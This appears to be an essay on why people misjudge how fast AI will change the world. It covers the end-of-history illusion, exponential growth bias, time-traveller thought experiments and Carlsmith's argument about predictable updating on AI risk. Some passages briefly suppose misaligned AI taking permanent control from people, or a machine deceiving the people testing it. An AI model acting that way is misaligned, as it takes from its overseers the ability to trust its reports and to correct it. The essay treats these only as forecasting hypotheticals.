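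The illusion may be stronger for personality than for life satisfaction. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. The participants rated the five main personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, as changing less than almost all the others. Wright and colleagues then estimated the real changes from eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. Personality had changed about as much as life satisfaction, income or self-esteem, and sometimes more. However, they had asked about the average person over a lifetime, so the study doesn't show whether people misjudge how much they themselves will change in the next ten years.

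That general belief could produce the illusion. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but expected no further change. Earlier research found that openness develops in roughly this way, so these people may have been applying what they knew about growing up, though Wright and colleagues' results suggest that such knowledge is not very reliable. This knowledge may also depend on where people live. The Psychologist reports that Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura found that Japanese and American participants differed in how susceptible they were to the illusion.

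The end-of-history illusion, like projection bias, concerns how people see themselves, so someone can be sure she will still love the same band in 2036 and also expect computers to be unrecognisable by then. The illusion matters for AGI mainly when people predict what they will want or put up with. A man who says he would never let a machine manage his savings is predicting what he will want after living with such machines for years.

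### Underestimating exponential growth

The evidence on exponential growth bears more directly on AI, because some of the most-watched measures of AI progress have grown exponentially. In the standard experiment, which Wagenaar and Sagaria published in 1975, people see a pollution index for five successive years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and guess its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Most people guess far too low. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value.

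People in these experiments behaved as if they were multiplying by a constant factor that was much too small, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a later paper from the same line of research. If the true factor is e^b, people act as if it were roughly e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2. In the pollution series b is 1, so the true factor is 2.72, and a β of 0.2 gives a factor of 1.22. Five years of growth at 1.22 takes the index from 148 to about 400, which the real series reaches after one year. Kurzweil is therefore slightly unfair to describe people's view as "intuitive linear", because they know that growth speeds up but greatly underestimate how much.

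Showing people more of an exponential growth series does not help them predict how it will continue, but reversing the series might. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* points out that if an index falls from 22,026 to 403 in four years, readers can easily believe that it will reach 3 five years later, although this is the same series in reverse.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) studied a real case, the spread of the coronavirus in March 2020. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, they asked Americans online to guess the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. People guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 46 percent. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. The researchers connect this with President Trump's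 habit of playing down the virus, so the size of the error may depend partly on whom people listen to.

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, gave 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, a simpler problem. They asked how many cases a country would have in 30 days if it had 974 now and the number grew by 26 percent a day, and they told the students not to use calculators. The answer is about a million, but the median student said 15,000. Adding the first day's 253 new cases thirty times over gives about 8,600, so the typical answer was much closer to straight-line growth than to the truth. Other students, assigned at random, got the same problem in different words.

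| | "Grows by 26% a day" | "Doubles every 3 days" |
|---|---|---|
| How many cases in 30 days? (About 1 million) | Median 15,000; 90% underestimated growth | Median 256,000; 67% underestimated growth |
| How long until there are 1 million cases? (30 days) | Median 30 days; 42% underestimated growth | Median 30 days; 21% underestimated growth |

The students asked *when* the country would reach a million cases did far better than those asked how many cases there would be. Something similar might work for AI. METR already gives its trend as a doubling time, and people may do better if asked when models will manage a three-month task than if asked what models will manage in two years.

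Teaching people about exponential growth has had mixed results. Wagenaar and Sagaria explained it to some of their participants, but they did no better than the others. Lammers and colleagues used three sentences to warn people that many forget how growth speeds up, and to tell them that coronavirus cases were doubling every three days. This reduced the error but did not remove it. In their last experiment, everyone was told the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. People who also had to estimate the number for every third day along the way gave a final figure 173 percent higher than people who made a single estimate. Lammers and colleagues suggest that instruction worked for them because the virus was in the news and people were worried about it. Schonger and Sele found that students who knew about the bias, and expected others to fall for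 it, still drastically underestimated the growth themselves.

People who extend an exponential trend in their heads will probably guess too low, even if somebody has warned them. This is the most solid of the results, and it applies readily to a manager or minister who hears that AI is doubling every few months. But in all these experiments, the growth really was exponential throughout the period tested. The United States had around 200,000 known coronavirus cases at the end of March 2020, and if cases had kept doubling every three days, every American would have caught the virus by early May. Even someone who understood exponential growth perfectly had to work out when it would slow down, and the manager has the same problem with AI.

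Direct evidence on predictions about AI comes from forecasting records, which don't isolate the cause of an error. Exponential growth bias would produce errors in the direction Todd found. But professional AI forecasters can calculate exponential growth, and they look at charts that show it as a straight line. Many of them probably saw the trend and expected it to slow. That judgment about chips, money and research could have been reasonable even though it turned out wrong.

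### Building the future from memory

Quoidbach and colleagues offer two explanations for the end-of-history illusion. One is vanity, since people who think well of themselves may not like the idea of becoming someone else. The other is that imagining something new is harder than remembering something that existed, and people may mistake the difficulty of imagining a change for a sign that the change is unlikely. This second explanation could apply to any unfamiliar future, and it would account for the habit of treating a strange world as an improbable one. Conversely, events seem to become more believable to people who have imagined them. Quoidbach and colleagues say their data cannot show what causes the illusion.

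In a 1994 study, the psychologist Thomas Ward asked college students to invent and draw animals that might live on another planet. Most drew creatures with two matching sides, sense organs such as eyes, and legs or other limbs. When Ward told some students in another experiment that the animal had feathers, they became more likely to give it wings and a beak. Ward called this structured imagination. People begin with a typical member of a category they know and alter some of its features, and the features they don't think to alter stay the same.

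The office manager with her better chatbot seems to be doing the same thing. She starts from an ordinary Tuesday at work and changes only the software, so the forty people and the meeting remain. Someone can hold the rest of the world constant this way without deciding to. Ward's students were not making forecasts, however, and their animals may not even have been bad guesses, since eyes have evolved many times on Earth and an alien animal might well have them. The study shows that people draw on memory when they imagine something new, but what they imagine can still be accurate.

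The psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis argue that imagination works this way because people imagine future events by recombining pieces of remembered ones, such as a face, a room or a quarrel. Brain scans show much the same regions at work when people remember and when they imagine. Damage to memory also seems to damage imagination. In 2007 a group that included Demis Hassabis, then a neuroscientist, asked five people with amnesia to imagine scenes such as lying on a tropical beach, and most could describe only disconnected fragments.

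If Schacter and Addis are right, people can picture a world with AGI only by using pieces of worlds they already know. This need not lead to false beliefs, though the risk is greatest for people who rely on the picture alone. Physicists reason well about ten-dimensional spaces they can't picture, and an economist can calculate wages in a fully automated economy without being able to say what a morning there would be like.

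### Getting used to change

People also adjust quickly to changes and stop seeing them as changes. Frances Moore and colleagues measured this for weather in a 2019 study of more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States. People posted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual, but these posts tailed off if the same temperatures came back year after year. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier. Yet extreme temperatures continued to make the general tone of their posts more negative, even after they had begun to mention the weather less.

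People may forget how impressive each advance in AI seemed beforehand. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", is supposed to have complained that as soon as something works, nobody calls it AI any more. Chess was once a standard test of machine intelligence, but after a computer beat Kasparov in 1997, many people decided that chess had only ever required fast calculation. Forgetting in this way would lead people to underestimate how fast AI is advancing and expect too little from the next few years.

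But people who stop calling a solved task "AI" may also have learned something. Before 1997 it was reasonable to think that a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess at the highest level. The computer that beat Kasparov could do nothing else, which showed that top-level chess didn't require broad intelligence. Habituation and learning can both lead people to say that chess doesn't count, and we can't tell from the remark alone which is responsible. To find out, researchers would have to ask people in advance what they would conclude if a machine succeeded, then ask them again afterwards. The evidence for the AI version of the effect is mostly anecdotal. Moore's figure of two to eight years was for temperatures, and there is little reason to expect the same for software.

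### Learning from an uneventful life

A rival explanation that requires no bias is that people may expect continuity because that is mostly what they have seen. Someone who turned 50 in 1945 had lived through two world wars, the rise of communism and the collapse of centuries-old empires, and had watched cars and radio become part of ordinary life. An American who turns 50 today has seen the arrival of the internet and smartphones, but the changes around her have mostly been slower and harder to see. In the early twentieth century, serious people discussed abolishing war, and Keynes and Bertrand Russell speculated about a future in which people would work far fewer hours. Educated Americans now tend to regard such talk as naive. On this view, they have drawn a sensible conclusion from the only period they have lived through, which happens to have been a quiet one.

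It is debatable how quiet the period was. The same 50-year-old has seen the end of the Soviet Union, the attacks of September 11, a financial crisis and a pandemic. Nobody had sequenced a whole human genome when she was a child. Biology may have changed more than people notice, because ending deaths from a disease changes daily routines less visibly than a family's first car does. People also still predict upheaval, as in arguments about the climate and American democracy.

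If experience is the cause, people who have lived through rapid change should find further rapid change easier to believe. Lammers and colleagues cite some support for this from a study in Israel in the early 1980s, when prices were rising extremely fast. It indicates that living with such growth can make people more receptive to information that corrects exponential growth bias. But Lammers and colleagues also cite studies in which people with relevant experience of growth processes still made the usual mistake.

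Experience may explain why people expect the world to stay the same, but it is a poorer explanation for the end-of-history illusion, in which people expect to stay the same themselves. Participants said they had changed a great deal in the past ten years, and if they had generalized from that, they would have expected to change a great deal in the next ten.

It matters in practice which explanation is right. If people expect continuity because their lives have been uneventful, their expectations should change once AI visibly alters their work, even if nobody teaches them about bias. If instead they can't extend an exponential curve in their heads, they may notice each change and still underestimate the next. AI researchers see these changes sooner than most people, and many of those in the Cybernews survey thought AGI was close or already here. That fits the explanation from experience, but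 researchers also know more about AI than the public, and people who chose to work on a technology probably already expected a lot from it.

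## Showing the present to someone from the past

People whose own lives have been uneventful can still imagine how today's world would look to someone from the past. Writers on AI use this exercise to argue that a prediction can sound crazy and still come true. The exercise is easier than picturing human-level machines, because everything the person from the past would see already exists.

### The visitor from 1750

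Wait But Why's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015), an essay by the blogger Tim Urban, begins by imagining that a time machine brings a man from 1750 to 2015. In his world, all transport runs on hay, and the fastest way to send a message is to shout or fire a cannon. In 2015, he sees cars on a highway, hears a concert that took place fifty years ago, and talks to people who were across the ocean that morning. Urban thinks "surprised" is too weak a word for his reaction, and that the man might actually die.

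Suppose the man from 1750 goes home and wants to shock someone else in the same way. A person from 1500 would have to redraw his map of the world but would cope well enough, because daily life in 1750 is not so different. To shock someone to death, the man would have to fetch a hunter-gatherer from about 12,000 BC who has never seen a city. The hunter-gatherer would have to go back more than 100,000 years, to people without fire or language. Urban calls the gap needed for a fatal shock a "Die Progress Unit". He puts it at over 100,000 years among hunter-gatherers, about 12,000 years after farming began, and a couple of hundred years since industrialization. Knowledge at Wharton reports a talk in which he used George Washington and Leonardo da Vinci as the time travelers and said that the units were getting "dramatically shorter".

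### True and false statements for 1901

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, mixes real facts with invented ones in *Stranger Than History* (2007). The piece grew out of a remark by the economist Robin Hanson, who wondered whether anyone could describe a fictional world that our ancestors could not tell from the real one.

Yudkowsky asks which of two lists of claims you would have believed in 1901. The first list is invented. It says that people who paint themselves a certain shade of blue-green fall upward, that billions of black spheres float in the sky and lower male prostitutes on bungee cords to anyone who pays, and that your grandchildren will think it evil to jail thieves instead of spanking them. The second list describes our own world in terms a person in 1901 could follow. It says that there is a speed limit of exactly 670,616,629.2 miles per hour, and that lengths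 and times change to enforce it. It also says that a network of billions of adding machines carries pornography disguised as numbers, and that your grandchildren will think it evil to say that a woman should not be president because she is black.

This is a fairer test than Urban's because the person from the past has a chance to be right. But Yudkowsky chose false statements that sound about as strange as the true ones, so of course strangeness doesn't separate them. His wording also matters, since a reader in 1901 might have found the internet quite believable if he had called it a telegraph in every home that also carries pictures.

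Commenters pointed out that physicists had been discussing the shrinking of moving objects since 1889, so the best physicists might not have found the speed limit crazy. Yudkowsky replied that specialists who follow a field closely often predict such things. He concluded that people have to study a subject in technical depth to judge what is possible, and that "surface absurdity counts for nothing".

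### Yourself ten years ago

Urban's visitor crosses 265 years, while most arguments about AGI concern the next three to thirty. A thought experiment closer to that timescale is to imagine showing today's AI to yourself in 2016 and noting what you would have called impossible. In a talk at Wharton around then, Urban said that AI had trouble telling a small pointy-eared dog from a cat. He also said that if you ask the music service Pandora for dating advice, "it will look at you blankly".

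People now ask chatbots for dating advice all the time. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 produced its prototype operating system in November 2026. Someone who had just heard Urban's talk might have believed that people would ask chatbots for dating advice, but would probably have called the operating system impossible within ten years.

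The exercise can work over even shorter periods. In December 2023 Mark Srednicki, a commenter on Scott Aaronson's blog, saw no sign that human-level AI was close, and remarked that ChatGPT had not even learned to multiply. The Olympiad result came nineteen months later. Srednicki had asked for something harder, a proof of a famous theorem about prime numbers using only elementary methods, so the result does not refute him. But in 2023 he might have been surprised to learn how quickly his complaint about multiplication would go out of date.

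Most people have to do this exercise from memory, so they may credit their past selves with too much foresight or too little. Aaronson, a computer scientist, can check his memory against a recording of a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky. In it, he said that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that for all he knew it could take thousands of years, and he repeated this when Yudkowsky expressed disbelief. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), Aaronson admits that he should have taken more seriously the possibility that AI would start to transform civilization within the next decade.

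Aaronson also defends his past self, arguing that hardly anyone foresaw what neural networks would do from about 2012 onwards. Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI, but the progress came from making the networks larger. Kurzweil predicted much of it, but his dates were so precise that Aaronson doubted he had a sound method. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knows of no principle he could have used to predict what happened. When the evidence appeared, he quickly changed his mind and took a position at OpenAI.

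In 2014, though, Aaronson had the idea that someone could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. By then he did not find the idea absurd, but he wondered why the experts weren't already trying it, assumed they had a good reason, and dropped it. Deferring to experts in this way is usually sensible for an outsider.

Aaronson asked his readers whether in 2010 they had foreseen the boom. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, had not. He says researchers thought they understood learning theory reasonably well, and that it implied that no method could make such progress in the foreseeable future. Ernie Davis, a computer scientist, did not foresee it in 2010, 2016 or 2019, and recalls predicting with complete confidence around 1988 that nothing like YouTube would ever exist. Peter Norvig, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, finds some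 of Kurzweil's predictions wildly optimistic, but he admits that Kurzweil's record is better than his own and has been leaning towards Kurzweil's side.

### The argument in premises

Laid out step by step, the argument behind all three versions goes like this:

1. Informed people of the past would have found the present implausible.
2. The present is real.
3. We stand to the future as those people stood to us.
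4. So when a prediction seems implausible to us, that is only weak evidence against it.

People may disagree about which parts of the present to show the visitor. A commenter on *Stranger Than History* listed facts that would once have seemed incredible to him, and some of them were about changes that never happened. Nobody had been to the moon since 1972, and the world still ran largely on fossil fuels. Anyone who shows 2026 to a past self should include this kind of surprise. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because software would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. A medical student who believed him then would be startled to find hospitals still hiring radiologists now.

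Belkin and Davis would have found the present implausible, but not every informed person would have. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, the median forecast was that AI would be able to write a good high-school history essay by 2026. ChatGPT could do it by the end of 2022, which would have surprised those researchers only because it came early.

Urban's thought experiment also doesn't show what people in 1750 thought possible. The visitor is shocked to see a car, but nobody asked him beforehand whether people would one day travel without horses. Benjamin Franklin, who was 44 that year, might have enjoyed a tour of 2015, given what he expected of the future. He later wrote that within a thousand years people might prevent or cure every disease, including old age, double the produce of farms with less labour, and make heavy loads weightless so that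 they are easier to move. He was right about farms, but so far nobody has cured old age or found a way to remove the weight of cargo.

Belkin's case counts more against Yudkowsky's advice than against the premise, because Belkin did study the subject in technical depth and the theory misled him. His disbelief had nothing to do with how strange a talking computer sounds. If experts' careful reasons can fail too, the exercise gives everyone grounds for humility but doesn't help them decide which predictions to believe instead. Belkin doubts that the lesson is worth much beyond "general humility".

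The conclusion also supports every strange prediction equally, whether it is AGI by 2030, a worldwide return to monarchy by 2030, or a general ban on computers. To defend the AGI prediction, someone needs evidence about AI that distinguishes that prediction from the others.

### How often absurd predictions come true

People remember the strange things that happened and forget the strange predictions that failed. A commenter on *Stranger Than History* objected that "most things that would have sounded silly in 1901 really were silly", so anyone that year who collected predictions as absurd as the true ones Yudkowsky lists would almost certainly have collected false ones.

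Suppose that in 1926 people wrote down 1,000 predictions about 2026 that sounded absurd to them and 1,000 that sounded ordinary, and that by 2026, 20 of the absurd ones and 400 of the ordinary ones had come true. Anyone showing the present to a visitor from 1926 would amaze him by choosing from those 20, and would leave out the 980 absurd predictions that failed. But the ordinary predictions were 20 times as likely to come true, so sounding absurd was still evidence that a prediction would fail, even though it misled people in 20 cases.

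The comparison with ordinary predictions is essential because detailed predictions usually fail even when they sound sensible. If only 30 of the 1,000 ordinary predictions had come true, their success rate would be 3 percent, compared with 2 percent for the strange ones, and strange predictions would be only slightly less likely to come true.

In his follow-up, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Yudkowsky makes the much stronger claim that over the last few centuries, people who dismissed predictions as absurd did worse than if they had said "I don't know". For a yes-or-no prediction, that presumably means giving it a 50 percent chance. One commenter accepted the claim only for absurd-sounding things that later happened, and pointed out that these are "a highly self-selected sample". He also remembered a list of predictions from 1900 of which perhaps half had come true or nearly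 so. That is weak evidence too, since people may be more likely to reprint a list that did well.

Another commenter defended Yudkowsky with some arithmetic, but left it incomplete. Suppose someone gives each of ten absurd-sounding predictions a 1 percent chance, and one comes true. She gave that set of results a probability of 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.9 percent. If she had given each prediction a 10 percent chance, the figure would be 3.9 percent, so she did about four times worse than she could have, as the commenter's argument implies. But if she had said "I don't know" and given each a 50 percent chance, the figure would be 0.1 percent, so her estimates were overconfident but still did about nine times better than that.

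But if by "absurd" she meant one chance in a million, the single success would leave her about a thousand times worse off than the person who shrugged. Yudkowsky's criticism is fair to people who treat a strange prediction as practically impossible, but it seems wrong about people who merely consider it unlikely.

How likely someone thinks a prediction is at the start affects how much evidence she needs to change her mind. If she starts at 2 percent, she reaches even odds after evidence that is about 50 times more likely if the prediction is true than if it is false. Several years of steady measurements might provide that. If she starts at one in a million, she needs evidence 20,000 times stronger, and in practice will probably never change her mind.

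Aaronson's mistake in 2009 was less obvious, because he thought he was being as uncertain as possible. He said his "uncertainty was in the exponent", meaning that he did not know whether to expect AI in tens, hundreds or thousands of years. Suppose he had given a 25 percent chance to each of four ranges, 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and 1,000 to 10,000. He would then have given AI a 25 percent chance of arriving within ten years and a 50 percent chance within a hundred. Those chances were high enough that anyone who really held that view in 2009 should have been preparing for AI.

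Aaronson says he put the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change, and that most of the world did the same with COVID in early 2020. He concludes that radical ignorance is never an excuse for assuming that everything will stay basically the same. His conclusion holds despite the base-rate objection, because assuming that nothing will change is also a prediction, and over a few decades it is usually false.

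### Whether change is speeding up

Our view of the future is like the view people in 1750 had of our time only if the coming changes are as large as the past ones. We also know far more physics than Franklin did. Yudkowsky himself notes that none of the twentieth century's surprises broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew by 1850. A commenter replied that nuclear reactions broke the 1850 version, and that physicists rescued the law by counting mass as energy. Even so, our greater knowledge gives us better reason than Franklin had to reject a prediction that conflicts with known physics.

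Urban's shrinking units suggest that future changes will come faster still, but he has only three units, and their lengths are guesses about how far forward an imaginary person would have to travel to die of shock. The unit became about eight times shorter in the step from hunter-gatherers to farmers, and about 45 times shorter in the step from farming to industry. If the next unit is eight times shorter again, it lasts about 33 years from 2015 and ends around 2048. If it is 45 times shorter, it lasted six years and ended in 2021, but the technology of 2021 would not have shocked a person from 2015 to death.

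In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), the economist Robert Gordon argues that progress has slowed, using another imaginary choice, this time between two bundles. The first includes running water, indoor toilets and all the electronics of 2002, such as a Windows 98 laptop that can reach Amazon, but nothing invented since. The second includes everything invented up to the present, such as Facebook and the iPad, but people who choose it have to carry water into the house and walk to an outhouse, even at 3 a.m. in the rain. He reports that audiences laugh because the first is so obviously better.

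The choice is easy partly because Gordon lets people keep the internet and takes away only ten years of additions to it, while plumbing was one of the largest improvements of the previous century. He is also measuring which invention people need most, not how fast inventions arrive. Most people would give up plumbing before fire, but that doesn't mean progress slowed down between the Stone Age and the nineteenth century.

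Cowen avoids this problem by comparing the same room, the kitchen, at different times. Americans replaced the wood stove and the icebox with electric or gas cookers and refrigerators in the first half of the twentieth century, and kitchens have changed much less since. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), Cowen wrote that apart from the internet, material life was not so different from what it had been in 1953. But the internet is a large exception, and other activities have changed by different amounts. These are rough figures for a fairly prosperous American.

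| | 1900 | 1960 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping food cold | Block of ice | Electric refrigerator | Electric refrigerator |
| Crossing the Atlantic | About six days by ship | About seven hours by jet | About seven hours by jet |
| Looking up an obscure fact | Trip to a library | Trip to a library | A few seconds on a phone |

How much the world seems to have changed depends on which activities and dates are compared. People will conclude that change has nearly stopped if they look at refrigerators and aeroplanes, or that it began only recently if they look things up for a living. Food storage, air travel and looking things up all changed enormously between 1900 and 2026, but hardly any of them did between 2010 and 2020.

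The right comparison depends on the prediction. AGI could arrive without changing kitchens, so the slow pace of change in kitchens is a poor reason to doubt it. A visitor from 2016 might be astonished by how programmers now work, even after seeing little new in the kitchen. But if someone predicts that robots will cook dinner in most homes by 2035, it is fair to point out how little kitchens have changed since 1960 and ask why the next nine years should be different.

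## Imagining one's own reaction to machines not yet built

Just as one can imagine showing today's AI to oneself in 2016, one can imagine encountering the AI of 2030. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy who has since joined Anthropic, asks how worried we will be when we can see such machines up close, and argues that we should be that worried now. The worry is existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning that machines with goals nobody intended kill everyone or permanently take control from people.

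Carlsmith noticed that when a model such as GPT-4 came out, many people who had not been worried about the risk from AI became much more worried. That makes sense for people who hadn't expected AI to improve so much so soon, or who learned something else at the same time, such as that experts were quitting their jobs over the risk. But anyone who had expected a model about as good as GPT-4 learned little from its release. Carlsmith calls changing one's mind in a way one could have foreseen "predictable updating". It is often a mistake, but it is sometimes perfectly rational.

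### Knowing without feeling

When someone first told Carlsmith about AI risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later read the arguments and took them seriously, but he still wasn't afraid. He could picture charred cities when he thought about nuclear war and hazmat suits when he thought about pandemics, but he had no picture for AI. He asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group where he then worked, how to imagine an AI killing people, and the person answered "whirling knives".

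At the time he thought his lack of fear might be a sign that the arguments were wrong. He now gives it less weight, partly because of how people think about war. A young man who enlists may sincerely say that he expects the trenches to be horrible and some of his friends to die, and still be shocked when it happens. Katja Grace, who ran the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, similarly points out that the Second World War was abstract to people in 1935 only because it hadn't happened yet.

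Death is Carlsmith's other example. Everyone knows they will die, yet a patient who sees her scans and hears that she has months to live often changes what she does with her time. She has learned roughly when she will die, but she already knew that her time with her family was limited, and she could have acted on that years earlier.

With AI, Carlsmith caught himself being surprised by things he already believed. He had used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but had never imagined that people would talk to smarter machines in the same way. When a better system answered him in a human-sounding voice, it felt like a discovery. In April 2023 he read about an experiment in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. Yet a friend had told him months before that such characters would soon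 exist, and he had agreed. He expects many people to make the same mistake about AI consciousness by starting to believe in it once machines have charming human faces, even though we can already predict that machines will have them.

These examples show that people can fail to fear something real. But Carlsmith chose wars and deaths because we already know they are real. A member of a sect may accept that the world will end in October and still pay into her pension, and she is right not to be afraid. Carlsmith grants that feelings sometimes protect people from bad arguments. So a lack of fear is weak evidence either way, and one has to look at the arguments themselves.

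### Why today's credence must equal the average of tomorrow's

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Suppose someone is about to find out whether some piece of evidence E exists, and wants to know whether a claim H is true. H can be true together with E or without it, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

and each of these terms can be split further:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

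The left side is her credence today. The two probabilities of H on the right are the credences she will have after she looks, if she responds to the evidence as she now thinks she should. So today's credence has to equal the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

Yudkowsky illustrates the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their judges reasoned. The judges took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because they believed witches pretended to be virtuous. Their reasoning breaks the rule, because if a wicked life makes guilt more likely, a good life has to make it less likely.

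Carlsmith's example uses GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She would in fact put the probability of catastrophe at 50 percent if it is, and at 10 percent if it isn't. But when she imagines the scary smart model in advance, it doesn't frighten her much, and she guesses that she would put the probability at only 20 percent.

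| | If GPT-6 is scary smart (80% likely) | If it is not (20% likely) | Credence today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual later reaction | 50% | 10% | 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% |
| The muted reaction she imagines | 20% | 10% | 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18% |

She therefore says 18 percent today when she should say 42. Carlsmith uses a bet to show what this could cost her, leaving aside the problem of collecting on it. She promises that if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, she will sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in a catastrophe. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 by then, so this looks like a good deal. When the model arrives, she thinks the ticket is worth $50 but has to sell it for $30.

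Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65 percent. These figures imply about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if the AI was built (5 ÷ 65). He was in effect predicting that, when faced with machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be 92 percent sure they would not cause a catastrophe. He realised that he would be far more frightened. If he had expected to put the risk at even 20 percent once such machines existed, his overall estimate should have been at least 13 percent (0.65 × 20). He soon more than doubled his estimate.

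### How much more worried one can expect to become

The rule also limits how likely a large change of mind can be. Suppose a person's credence is p, and q is the chance that it will later be at least x times as large. Even if her credence falls to zero in every other case, the average of her later credences is at least q × xp. That average has to equal p, so q can't be more than 1/x. The same limit applies to the chance that her credence will *ever* get that high, since she can apply the rule to the first moment it does.

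Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent should therefore see at most a 50 percent chance that her estimate will ever reach 2 percent, and at most a 10 percent chance that it will ever reach 10 percent. The limit is much tighter for very low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002 percent, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate should see at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1 percent, since that would be a 50,000-fold increase. If she thinks a model as impressive as GPT-6 is as likely as not to be built, seeing it can at most double her estimate, to 0.00004 percent.

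Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to people who are waiting for respectable support. Suppose a sceptic keeps her probability below one in a thousand because no journal like *Nature* has published the argument. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that one will in the next few years, and that the paper would raise her probability above 1 percent, that possibility alone should put her above one in a thousand now (0.1 × 1 percent).

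People who are nearly certain of catastrophe face the same limit, because it applies to their credence in survival. Someone who is 99.99 percent sure of catastrophe gives survival a 0.01 percent chance. Falling to 99 percent would raise her credence in survival a hundredfold, so she can give at most a 1 percent chance to ever falling that far. She can give at most a 0.1 percent chance to ever falling to 90 percent. She has to be almost sure that nothing will give her even modest hope, not a treaty, a breakthrough in understanding neural networks, or ten quiet years with superhuman machines, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that.

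In 2018 Carlsmith overheard someone who worried about AI say, offhand, that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. Spee's judges reasoned the same way. If signs of deception in AI systems are a reason to worry more, failing to find them after a proper search must be a reason to worry less.

### The river and the waterfall

People can sometimes reasonably predict the direction in which they will change their minds. Someone who is 99 percent sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should expect to become more confident. She can't move to 100 percent in advance, because there is a 1 percent chance that she will fall to zero, which keeps the average of her possible later confidence levels at 99 percent.

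Katja Grace suggested a case to Carlsmith that is closer to AI. You are in a boat on a river, and you think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign a mile from here will say so. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill you. Your chance of dying is now 8 percent. You will probably not see the sign, and your chance of dying will then rise to 10 percent. So you should expect to become more worried, even though you expect to survive.

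Someone may think that AGI will probably arrive by 2070 and will probably be safe. As it gets closer, she should become more worried, and then less worried once it has arrived and nothing terrible has happened. This holds only if she can't tell beforehand how dangerous it will be. Carlsmith thinks some dangers from AI may give little warning, but he expects others to leave clues that people should look for. Even without clues, her worry should increase only slightly. If she considers AGI's arrival 80 percent likely, learning that it will arrive can raise her credence in a disaster to at most 1.25 times what it was, for example from 8 percent to 10 percent.

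Credences can also fall predictably. Suppose someone at the end of 2026 thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent a year until 2050 and zero after that. Her total is about 21 percent. If there has been no catastrophe by the end of 2038 and she has learned nothing else, her total will be about 11 percent.

Seeing others slowly come round to your view proves less than it seems to, though people who worried about AI early sometimes feel vindicated by it. Suppose most forecasters give each of ten predictions a 90 percent chance, and one bold forecaster gives each 99 percent. Nine come true, and each time she sees the others move towards her view. But if we score each prediction by the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), her average error is 0.098 and theirs is 0.090. She was overconfident, and her larger error on the one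 failed prediction outweighed her smaller errors on the other nine.

### Whether to trust one's future reaction

A person who is afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once she is on the plane. She shouldn't raise her estimate today, because she knows her future self will be wrong. The rule requires her to match today's estimate to her later one only if she trusts her later judgment. Carlsmith accepts this and says that whether to trust one's future self is a judgment call. He usually trusts his own because he will have seen more by then, and because some things are hard to grasp from far away. Carlsmith writes that a journalist may have the right number of casualties, but that he trusts the soldier to know what a casualty is.

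This comparison only half supports him. The soldier knows better how bad a casualty is, but the journalist still counts casualties more accurately, and estimating the probability of a catastrophe is more like counting. To tell the two apart, she can ask what the machine would have to do to justify raising her estimate from 20 percent to 50. If it would have to deceive the people testing it, she can estimate the chance of that now and include it. If she can only say that it would be frightening to be in the same room, fear may be raising her estimate, as it would on the aeroplane.

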